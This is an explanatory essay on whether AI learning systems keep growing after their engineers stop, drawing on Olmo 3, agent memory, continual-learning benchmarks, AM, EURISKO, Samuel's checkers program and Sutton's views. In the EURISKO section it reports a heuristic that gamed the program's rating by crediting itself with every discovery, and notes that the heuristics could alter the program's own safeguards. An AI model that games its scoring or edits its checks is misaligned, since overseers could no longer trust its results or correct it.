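# Whether learning systems develop beyond their initial design without further engineering

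## What counts as growth beyond a system's design

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour depends on its experience as well as on instructions people wrote for it. Neural networks, which underlie almost all current artificial intelligence, are the main example. Engineers choose the system's layout, learning procedure and training material, and the system acquires its abilities through training. Researchers disagree about whether a system can keep gaining abilities from experience alone once the engineers stop, or whether its design fixes what it can become until people work on it again.

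Some of the disagreement comes from loose terms. One person can say that a chatbot keeps learning after its release and another that it learns nothing. Both can be right, because the first is talking about files stored outside the model and the second about the model itself.

### From an untrained network to a deployed agent

The training of Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easy to follow because the developers published the data, settings and intermediate versions for every stage. Olmo 3 is not among the strongest models of 2026, but its training was structured in the usual way.

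A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The larger Olmo 3 model has about 32 billion weights. The fixed layout of layers and connections is called the architecture. Olmo 3 uses the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in which a mechanism called attention helps the network pick out the parts of a text that matter most. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that in three out of four layers, attention reaches back over only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training does not change this limit, which was chosen by the model's designers and reduces the computation needed to run the model.

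Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is gibberish. To change that, the engineers need an objective, meaning a score for training to improve, and a learning rule, meaning a procedure that turns experience into changes in the system. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the objective is to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. The learning rule is a form of gradient descent. After each batch of text the training program works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the prediction error, and then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

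θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η for the step size, or learning rate.

The training schedule sets the order, length and settings of the phases. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates and then fell along a smooth curve. The model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or a little under 700,000 updates. It then trained on 100 billion tokens with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 100 billion that included many long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs. In post-training, the model learned to reason through a question before answering. It imitated worked examples, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded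 good answers.

All this took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and people intervened throughout. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates side by side for the worked-example phase, merged parallel runs, chose among saved versions and restarted after crashes. They explain that the theory of post-training is too undeveloped to predict the right settings, so they had to find them by experiment.

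After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, however many questions it answers. The model can still use the text in its input. If that text includes a few examples of an unfamiliar format, the model will often follow it. This is called in-context learning, and on its own it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input.

Software around a model can preserve information after a task ends. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Under the fuller definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where information is kept and when to stop. The notes, files and saved skills that carry over from one task to the next make up the agent's persistent state.

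A model's weights are usually frozen once it is in use, but they don't have to be. According to Daily Dose of DS, a machine-learning tutorial site, the coding-tool company Cursor described a method in March 2026 for updating a model already in use. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

### Learning as an update

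An agent can therefore change in two places, its weights and its persistent state. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional work for AI agents, put both into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

At step n the system has weights θₙ and persistent state sₙ. It receives new experience eₙ, which may include its own actions, their results, and any feedback or examples from outside. The update procedure Uₙ turns these into the weights and state for the next step. When the weights are frozen, only s changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a similarly broad update procedure, which may change weights, edit the standing instructions, write to an external memory, or do nothing.

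The formula helps to separate three kinds of growth that the word "learning" runs together.

The simplest kind of growth is gaining knowledge under a fixed learning rule. For example, an agent might discover that a company's database stores some prices in cents and others in dollars, and remember this without any change in how it learns.

A system can also gain new abilities under a fixed learning rule. Gradient descent did not change while Olmo 3 went from producing gibberish to solving mathematics problems. New abilities are hard to separate from new knowledge, since someone who knows a database well can also do things with it that a newcomer cannot. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) offers a usable way to separate them, based on how far the gain transfers. A system may do better on a near-copy of an old task, on an unseen variant of it, or on a different task that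 shares some of its structure. Success on a near-copy may require only a stored answer, so the further the gain transfers, the stronger the case for calling it an ability.

Finally, the learning rule can also change, which is why U has a subscript in the formula. Zhao and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for retained changes that improve how the system makes later improvements. An agent would qualify if it rewrote its procedure for checking what it has learned and then learned more reliably, but not if it only added notes. A system also would not qualify if its engineers trained its note-keeping procedure before release and then froze it, because the procedure no longer develops after release.

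This last kind of growth is hard to define. If an engineer writes a program that revises an agent's note-taking rules, one can always call that program the "real" learning rule and point out that it never changed. The formula does not determine what counts as the learning rule. A more practical question is whether later learning improves in ways that nobody specified.

### What people supply

"Without further engineering" needs the same treatment, because engineering is several things and they can stop at different times. People supply:

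- the architecture, such as the reach of attention in each layer;
- the learning rule, whether gradient descent or a routine for saving notes;
- the objective, from predicting the next token to winning a game;
- the data, or the environment in which the system acts;
- the schedule, including the decision to stop one phase and begin another;
- checks on answers, through a verifier such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human grader;
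- repairs, when a run crashes, drifts or learns the wrong thing.

The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik think the length of such a list is the problem. In their account, people do the learning for the system. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) compares present practice to an assembly line, where specialists prepare different data and rewards for each part of the model.

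Every artificial system depends on at least some of the listed inputs, since somebody built it. Systems differ in how many of those inputs continue after a given date and how much they contribute. After the first release of Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and got a better model, Olmo 3.1. The longer run needed no new architecture or objective, but people had to keep it going, and it still used questions and checks that people had prepared. Cursor updates its model's weights based on users' behaviour, but engineers designed the rewards, and the company tests each candidate for lost abilities before release. Both systems improved with some new engineering, though less than a new model needs.

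Human feedback is hard to classify. A programmer who deletes a bad suggestion during ordinary work is part of the agent's environment, while an expert who writes a marking scheme for the agent to learn from is supplying a check. Both could give the same criticism, so classifying it requires knowing why the person gave it.

### The reset test

These distinctions make the question testable. A researcher can stop all human input, let the system run with only feedback from the world, and compare it with a copy reset to its starting condition. If the experienced system does better on the same tasks, the improvement came from its experience.

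The copy is there because a high score proves little. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, point out that a generally strong system can do well with no learning at all, while a weaker one improves steadily and still scores lower. They run each system twice. In the stateful run it keeps its earlier experience; in the stateless run it meets each problem fresh. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two rewards:

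gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

In one of their tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the database's quirks can skip queries that a version without memory has to repeat. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so outdated memories start to hurt the agent's performance.

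To compare tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made. Suppose a system saves 60% of its budget without memory and 70% with it, and the maximum is 100%. It has gained 10 points out of a possible 40, or 25%.

The two runs have to match in everything else, or a longer input or extra computing time could be mistaken for learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which applies the method to AI research tasks, holds the model, task, environment, time budget and evaluation the same. How to reset a system depends on where it stores its experience. If it keeps notes in a file, one clears the file, and if it also updates its weights, one has to restore the earlier weights as well.

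The difference can be negative. *No Reset* (2026) removed the resets between tasks in two existing benchmarks and found that accuracy dropped for some models. The agents reused scripts and finished faster, but they carried unchecked assumptions into later tasks. Having a memory is therefore not evidence of growth unless the comparison shows a benefit.

Existing experiments carry out the second half of this test, the comparison with a reset copy, much better than the first. In *Continual Learning Bench*, people chose environments with a hidden regularity to discover, arranged for informative feedback and fixed the order of the problems. A positive gain there is real learning from experience, but in a setting that people prepared for that purpose. The test also does not show which kind of growth took place. Showing that requires new tasks that the stored experience does not already answer,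 and a later measurement to check whether the gain lasted.

### Three cases

An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another. Its designer supplied the whole rule, and it stores nothing from one day to the next, so a reset copy behaves identically. Dupoux and colleagues distinguish control systems like this, whose designers solve the problem in advance, from adaptive ones, which estimate some quantity while running. A thermostat that measured how fast a particular house warms up would be adaptive, and for a while it would overshoot less than a reset copy. This counts as growth in knowledge, but it is very limited, because the designer chose the one number to be learned and the thermostat can't improve further once its estimate is good.

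A program can learn a board game by playing against itself. People supply the architecture, the learning rule, the objective of winning and the rules of the game, which serve as both environment and verifier. The program can then train without further human involvement. Each game produces new experience that changes the weights, and after enough games the program beats a copy with its original weights. It has gained abilities under a fixed learning rule, without anyone showing it good moves. However, its engineers gave it an environment that provides unlimited practice and judges every result correctly. Whether anything similar is available outside games is a separate question.

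The deployed chatbot with a notes file is the hardest of the three to classify. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, starts every session with an empty context, and two kinds of file carry knowledge from one session to the next. Users write one kind, which contains standing instructions for a project, and the model writes the other, choosing what to save from the corrections and preferences it encounters. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the model's notes, whichever is less, and the model opens the rest when it needs it. Users can edit or delete any of these notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar arrangement that developers can use in their own applications.

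In the formula, θ stays fixed and s grows. A fair reset would delete the model's own notes from one copy but keep the users' instructions in both, since those instructions are human input. If the agent with notes then does better, it has learned something. Such notes mostly hold knowledge, such as who the user is, what the deadline is, and which approach failed last week. A note that records a general method might count as a new ability if it helps on work unlike the task that produced it. Anthropic's engineers set the rules for loading and trimming notes, and adding notes does not change those rules.

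### Three views and six points of dispute

The first view is that a system develops only as far as the inputs people give it allow, and going further takes more engineering. The second is that general learning methods produce the growth, so people need to supply little beyond a broad learning rule, plenty of experience and the computing power to use it. The third is that a trained model can keep learning with its weights frozen, through the text it works on and the state its harness preserves.

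People who hold these views disagree on six questions: what biological development implies for machines, what determines the stages a network passes through in training, whether learners need a planned curriculum, whether networks can keep learning by updating their weights without losing earlier abilities or the capacity to learn, whether agents improve with experience after training ends, and whether systems can improve from practice they generate themselves.

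## The view that growth stops where the engineering stops

An early statement of this view concerns a machine that could not learn. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of a paper on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, with long notes of her own. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. The University of St Andrews' quotations page, *Ada Lovelace*, also includes her comparison of the engine with a Jacquard loom, which wove flowers and leaves from patterns on punched cards.

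Taken literally, the remark is wrong about learning systems. The developers of Olmo 3 could not have written out the rules by which it solves mathematics problems, and if they could have, they would not have needed to train it. But the objection can be revised slightly to account for this. People now specify the training instead of the behaviour, and the system acquires what that training makes possible. On this view, the system stops growing when people stop arranging new training.

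### Who does the learning

Dupoux and colleagues make the modern case for this view, writing that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. If a model does not suit the conditions it is used in, experts have to collect new data and build another. A larger training set doesn't solve the problem, because there are always more unusual cases and the world keeps changing.

"Essentially nothing" is too strong for an agent that keeps notes, or for Cursor's regularly updated model. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge recent work on adaptation during use but call it minor variations on a rigid system. They say the systems still can't choose what to learn from, switch between ways of learning, or notice how well the learning is going, all of which people now do for them.

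Dupoux and colleagues see three roadblocks. One is that research on learning has split into separate fields. Some researchers study learning from observation, which they call System A. Infants learn this way when they get better at hearing the sounds of their native language, and so does a language model in pretraining. Others study learning from action, or System B, as when a child learns to walk by trial and error. System A handles enormous amounts of data, but it cannot select the data it needs next and is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations. System B can find new solutions but needs a great many attempts. If engineers joined the two, A could predict the results of B's actions, so B would need fewer attempts, and B's actions could produce the data that A lacks.

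The next roadblock is that the system's learning is outsourced to engineers. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller, System M, to take over their work. It would monitor a few signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and open or close the connections among System A, System B and a memory of past events. A robot needs this kind of switching to learn by imitation, because it has to watch a person, work out which of its own movements would have the same effect, try them, and watch again. Robot developers usually avoid this problem by having people operate the robot remotely, so that the data already contain the right movements.

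The last roadblock is that nobody has an effective way to build such a system at scale, since A, B and M each depend on the others already working. The proposed solution is two nested loops of training. Let φ stand for the settings with which an agent starts life, which play the part of a genome. Then:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

During one lifetime, A and B change through contact with the environment, Env, while M controls the process and stays fixed. A fitness function then scores the whole lifetime, and the outer loop adjusts φ to get better scores. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so it would need millions of simulated lives, which would take a great deal of computation.

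Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that people would still write the fitness function and build the environments. Data selection, the schedule and the update rules would become part of the system. Because M never changes during an agent's lifetime, the agent would gain knowledge and abilities but could not revise its learning rule.

Dupoux and colleagues think autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away but worth working towards. Their evidence is about how people train systems today, so it supports the view that growth stops where the engineering stops only while people train them that way.

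### What the laboratories pay for

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar judgement from what AI companies buy. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where AI models practise using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

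Patel thinks this spending is hard to reconcile with a belief that human-like AI is close. People don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might one day use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them in advance is a waste of money, and if they won't, AI that could take over nearly all knowledge work is not imminent.

One of Patel's examples comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding, among other tasks, whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply missed what makes employees valuable. Laboratories prepare their slides differently, and building a separate training pipeline for every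 such task would cost more than it saved, whereas a new employee learns the task from a few corrections.

One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills particular to one company. Another objection is that laboratories only need enough training to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. This plan would also give laboratories no reason to train models to make PowerPoint slides, since an automated researcher would not need that skill.

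Spending is decent evidence of what companies expect from their next few models. It is weaker evidence of what they expect later, since a company selling a model this year would train it to use Excel even if on-the-job learning were certain to arrive in three years. That possibility is compatible with Patel's own forecast in December 2025 that laboratories would release something called continual learning within a year, and that human-level continual learning would take perhaps another five to ten years.

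The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already answered an earlier essay in which Patel treated on-the-job learning as the bottleneck. Greenblatt agreed that such learning is very useful, but thought something else holds agents back on most useful tasks. At the time, agents could not match a software engineer given three hours, usually because they worked badly as agents or got confused. If he is right, companies may be training agents in one skill after another because that fixes the more pressing weakness, whatever they think about on-the-job learning.

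Greenblatt also doubted that human and machine learning differ in kind. People at work notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning can work the same way. Current systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities can improve gradually.

This reply is most convincing for short, self-contained tasks. A three-hour programming test can leave out the months of familiarity that an employee brings to a large project, so it can understate the disadvantage of lacking that familiarity.

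### AM and EURISKO

Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares today's trade in expert demonstrations to the era of expert systems, when programmers encoded specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. During that era, Douglas Lenat built two programs, AM and EURISKO, to make discoveries on their own. AM grew for a while and then stalled, and Lenat spent years finding out why.

Lenat (1976) started his program *AM* with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had 25 fields for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them blank. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for doing each. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and used its heuristics to fill in the blank field. This produced new concepts, which had blank fields of their own to fill.

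AM started without any concept of number. When it searched for examples of equal sets, it found very few, and one of its heuristics was to loosen any test that nearly everything fails. One looser version of equality held between any two sets of the same size, which is a first step towards counting. Another heuristic was to take a function whose results can be put in order and examine the inputs that give the extreme results. AM applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors and found the numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes. It then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

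All the mathematics that AM discovered entirely on its own was already known. This was still real growth, because the 115 concepts AM started with included nothing about primes.

AM's progress then slowed because it had moved into number theory with heuristics that people had written for sets, and it could not produce powerful new ones. Lenat responded with EURISKO, which treated heuristics as another subject to study, so that they could be applied to each other.

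Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that made a small change in how it made later changes, a kind of growth that learning systems rarely show. One of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to another heuristic, replacing an "and" in that heuristic's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tested them in use, and kept two. One of them was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

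Such successes took years to arrive, after repeated early failures. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed the difficulty to representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. AM stored each definition as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering the code. For instance, the definition of a set of sets took about two lines, and changing "set" to "list" throughout gave a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. This worked because Lisp has deep connections with mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas are short in Lisp and a small change to one often produces another.

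As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and small changes to code of that length rarely produce anything useful. The problem was worse for heuristics from the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long and Lisp is not especially suited to expressing rules of thumb.

Lenat made the repair by breaking the heuristics into many small, specialised parts, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO then began to produce useful heuristics. It also did a little of this repair work itself, inventing about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics. In roughly 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

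EURISKO did much better at Traveller, a war game whose players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game by hand and left EURISKO to fight simulated battles and turn the results into design rules. Most human entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of its designs illegal or useless, so it could not win again by reusing stored answers. EURISKO won in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships, helped by general heuristics it had formed the year before.

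But after every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat went through EURISKO's results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded good ones. He credited himself with 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson likewise reported that the program had designed its fleet "with some help from its inventor".

Some repairs were necessary because EURISKO could change itself. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. The heuristics could alter any of the program's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to prevent them from changing a small part of the program.

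This case supports the first view, because the system stalled while its design was fixed and improved after a person changed the design. The explanation for the stall is less certain than the stall itself. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM's promise "was not borne out", but considered Lenat's attempt to explain the trouble novel in a field that usually dropped its projects after a few examples. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand AM's successes and failures. Lenat also admitted that his reasoning was somewhat circular, because he had drawn his lessons from the same experiences they were supposed to explain.

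### How near is the limit?

AM's trouble suggests a more general argument. If people fix a system's architecture and objective, they also fix the range of things it can become, and learning only selects from that range.

A simple count shows that this view is true. A network with N weights, each stored in b bits, has at most 2ᴺᵇ possible settings. With 32 billion weights of 16 bits each, that is 2 to the power of 512 billion. Training can move the network among these settings but not outside them. The objective narrows the range further. Gradient descent changes weights only in ways that should lower the error, so training does not reinforce an ability that never helps to lower it. Where the slope of the error, ∇L, is zero, the weights stop changing.

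But the number is so large that it doesn't show how close a particular model has come to the best available setting. It also covers only the weights. An agent that can write and save programs can do things its weights alone could not, much as a processor can run software its makers never thought of. So a limit exists, but the claim that it is near needs separate evidence.

Lenat warned that a discovery program experimenting in a simulator cannot get beyond the knowledge built into the simulator. From a simulation of Newton's physics it might recover Newton's laws, or Lagrange's reformulation of them, but not Einstein's. The Traveller rules confined EURISKO just as strictly, since it could never submit an illegal fleet. Yet the game's designers had concluded from a detailed mathematical model of the game that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships. EURISKO easily beat fleets of that kind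 while staying within the rules, so the rules allowed much stronger fleets than the designers had found.

Evidence that a limit is near would come from a system that keeps learning under fixed conditions, levels off, and improves again only when people change its design. AM comes close to this. A deployed chatbot is not an example, because it stopped learning when its developers switched off the updates to its weights. Olmo 3 had not reached its limit at its first release, since a longer run of the same training improved it.

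### If machines did the engineering

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts much of the criticism of present systems, agreeing that they need far more data than people do and that what they learn transfers poorly. It replies that AI systems may take over AI research and then design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

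The argument depends on separating a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought therefore expects that a better learning algorithm, even one developed entirely inside a data centre, would work on ordinary jobs. Collecting the data would not take long, because a thousand people in one occupation would supply about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months.

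Forethought concedes that automating AI research may itself have to wait for data. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly, companies might need practice material for most parts of a researcher's job, which is the skill-by-skill training that Patel describes. It also concedes that progress would become harder above the level of the best human experts, because companies now improve their data largely by collecting what experts already know, and beyond that level AI would have to construct better examples for itself. Models would also have to learn new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations from which they learned the old ones. Still, Forethought would be surprised if the problems that arise after AI takes over its own research more than doubled the time the process takes.

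AM weakens this argument because its method also looked general. When Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive with them as it had been with sets. It failed when applied to heuristics because it depended on a match between Lisp and mathematics that Lenat recognised only later. The transformer has worked on a much wider range of subjects than AM did, so Forethought's examples deserve more weight, but an algorithm can be specialised in ways that nobody notices until it fails on a new subject.

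Patel also doubts the earlier step, in which a system that learns poorly discovers how to learn well. Forethought thinks this is possible because AI could match human researchers overall, despite learning less efficiently, by working faster, running in more copies and having more knowledge. No experiment has settled whether this forecast is right.

If AI systems come to design architectures, learning rules and practice tasks for their successors, the engineering will still be going on. Someone who thinks growth stops where the engineering stops could accept this, because each system would still depend on its designers, human or not.

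## The view that general learning methods carry the growth

The opposing view is that people need to supply only a general learning method, and that experience and computing power then produce most of the system's development. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave an early version of this view in his reply to Lovelace. He agreed that the machines of her day gave her no reason to think they could learn, but he did not think this showed that no machine could. He answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher.

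Turing added that machines often surprised him, because someone can know a machine's rules without seeing everything that follows from them. Surprise is weak evidence of growth, since even a machine that learns nothing can surprise someone who predicts its behavior carelessly. Another of his comparisons is more relevant to growth. An idea put into a machine might act like a hammer on a piano string, which sounds for a while and goes quiet, or like a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. Turing asked whether anyone could make a machine that was "supercritical" in this sense. Lenat's AM did not meet this description, because it stalled.

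### Turing's child machine

Turing estimated that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience, so programmers could write only the initial state, as a program that simulates a child's mind, and then teach it. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, because a simple mechanism would be easy to program.

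In Turing's proposal, a teacher could reward or punish the machine to make its last action more or less likely to happen again. But rewards and punishments carry very little information. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding them all. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well.

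Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because a person who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a remedy. His plan therefore includes plenty of engineering, but people don't have to write down everything the adult knows. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. He had taught one such machine a few things himself, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

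### Samuel's checkers program

A working example came within a few years. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, completed a program in 1955 that learned to play checkers (draughts). Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explained how a later version worked. To choose a move, the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the most damaging reply. The score was a weighted sum:

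score = P + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

P is the advantage in pieces. Each f measures another feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each c is that feature's weight. The program had to learn these weights, including whether a feature was good or bad.

Samuel's program had no correct scores to learn from, so it relied on looking ahead, which gives a more trustworthy score. After each move, the program compared the score it had stored for its previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the stored score was too low, the features that had counted in the position's favour probably deserved more weight, and if it was too high, less.

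The program practiced by playing both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha adjusted its weights during a game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program treated this as a dead end and set Alpha's leading weight to zero. The program also kept 22 features in reserve and regularly swapped one in for the feature that seemed least useful.

The program played its first games extremely poorly. After 28 games, people were calling it a better-than-average player. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

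Samuel still supplied a great deal. He wrote the rules, the look-ahead and all 38 features, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features. He also fixed P. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have become steadily better at giving its pieces away. When the learning in those first 28 games was erratic, he changed the procedure in four ways and used the results to choose the starting features for the next run. But he refused to give the program standard openings or other expert advice on how to play.

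Eight years later, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay masters. He was more critical in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983). Samuel wrote that the original method of adjusting weights had soon approached a plateau, and that its replacement had weaknesses even players below master level could exploit. He now thought that leaving out the masters' reasoning had been a serious mistake. He proposed asking them why the moves they rejected were bad and storing their answers in the computer.

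This plateau seems to resemble AM's, but it has another possible explanation. Samuel's program could only reweight and combine features he had thought of, so the human knowledge built into it may have limited it. Later game programs support this explanation. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and Go but no such list of features, and it became stronger than any human player.

### The Bitter Lesson

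Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found modern reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have repeatedly made a mistake by doing what Samuel proposed in his epilogue. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases this argument on the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if the power of their computers were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results, and it does help within a single project. But over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available. Methods full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to make good use of it, so their performance levels off and simpler methods overtake them.

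Sutton's examples cover several decades. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that searched for edges and other shapes that people had specified.

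Sutton concludes from this that the contents of minds are too complex to write down. He argues that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity, and he identifies search and learning as the two that keep improving with more computation.

The history is good evidence against hand-written knowledge, but weaker evidence about growth within one system. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, as Sutton acknowledges. In speech recognition, researchers replaced the whole method more than once between the 1970s and 2019. The field improved because researchers, rather than the systems themselves, switched to more general methods.

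In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton said that AI needs sophisticated algorithms, so long as they scale with computation instead of human input. He considers large language models an example both for and against his essay. They became far more capable by learning from the internet with enormous amounts of computation, but the internet is finite, and he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back.

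### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, propose an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made, and that AI systems have already used much of the best of it. To go further, they conclude, an agent has to learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

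Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of short, unconnected conversations. It could then pursue long-term goals and correct itself along the way. It would act and observe through many channels besides text, and it would plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

Its rewards would come from the world too. At present a human rater often judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so an idea that the rater fails to appreciate receives no reward. Silver and Sutton would reward measurable results, such as a language student's exam marks. People could still give feedback if they have experienced the result, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than judging its recipe.

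People would still set the goals. If a user asked to get fitter, a separate network could turn the request into a measure combining heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and revise the measure if the user was unhappy with it. Silver and Sutton hope a little human guidance of this kind will support a great deal of independent learning. This will work only if the measurements are harder to cheat than EURISKO's ratings were.

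Sutton now also wants learning to continue after release because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

The two men reject synthetic data, or training examples generated by a program, as a way around the shortage of human data. Javed asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. It could learn from its own flights, but making synthetic data for it would require experts who already understood the problem. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies successfully train mostly in simulation.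 Javed replied that people had to build those simulators and fix them whenever they didn't match real driving. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

Like Dupoux and colleagues, Sutton and Javed think engineers do too much of the learning in present systems, but they are more optimistic about how soon that could change. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab with Javed, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). In his announcement, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab aims to build a network with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's memory chips but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten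 years. He also concedes that no current system can form its own abstractions, learn how the world works in terms of them, and use that knowledge to plan.

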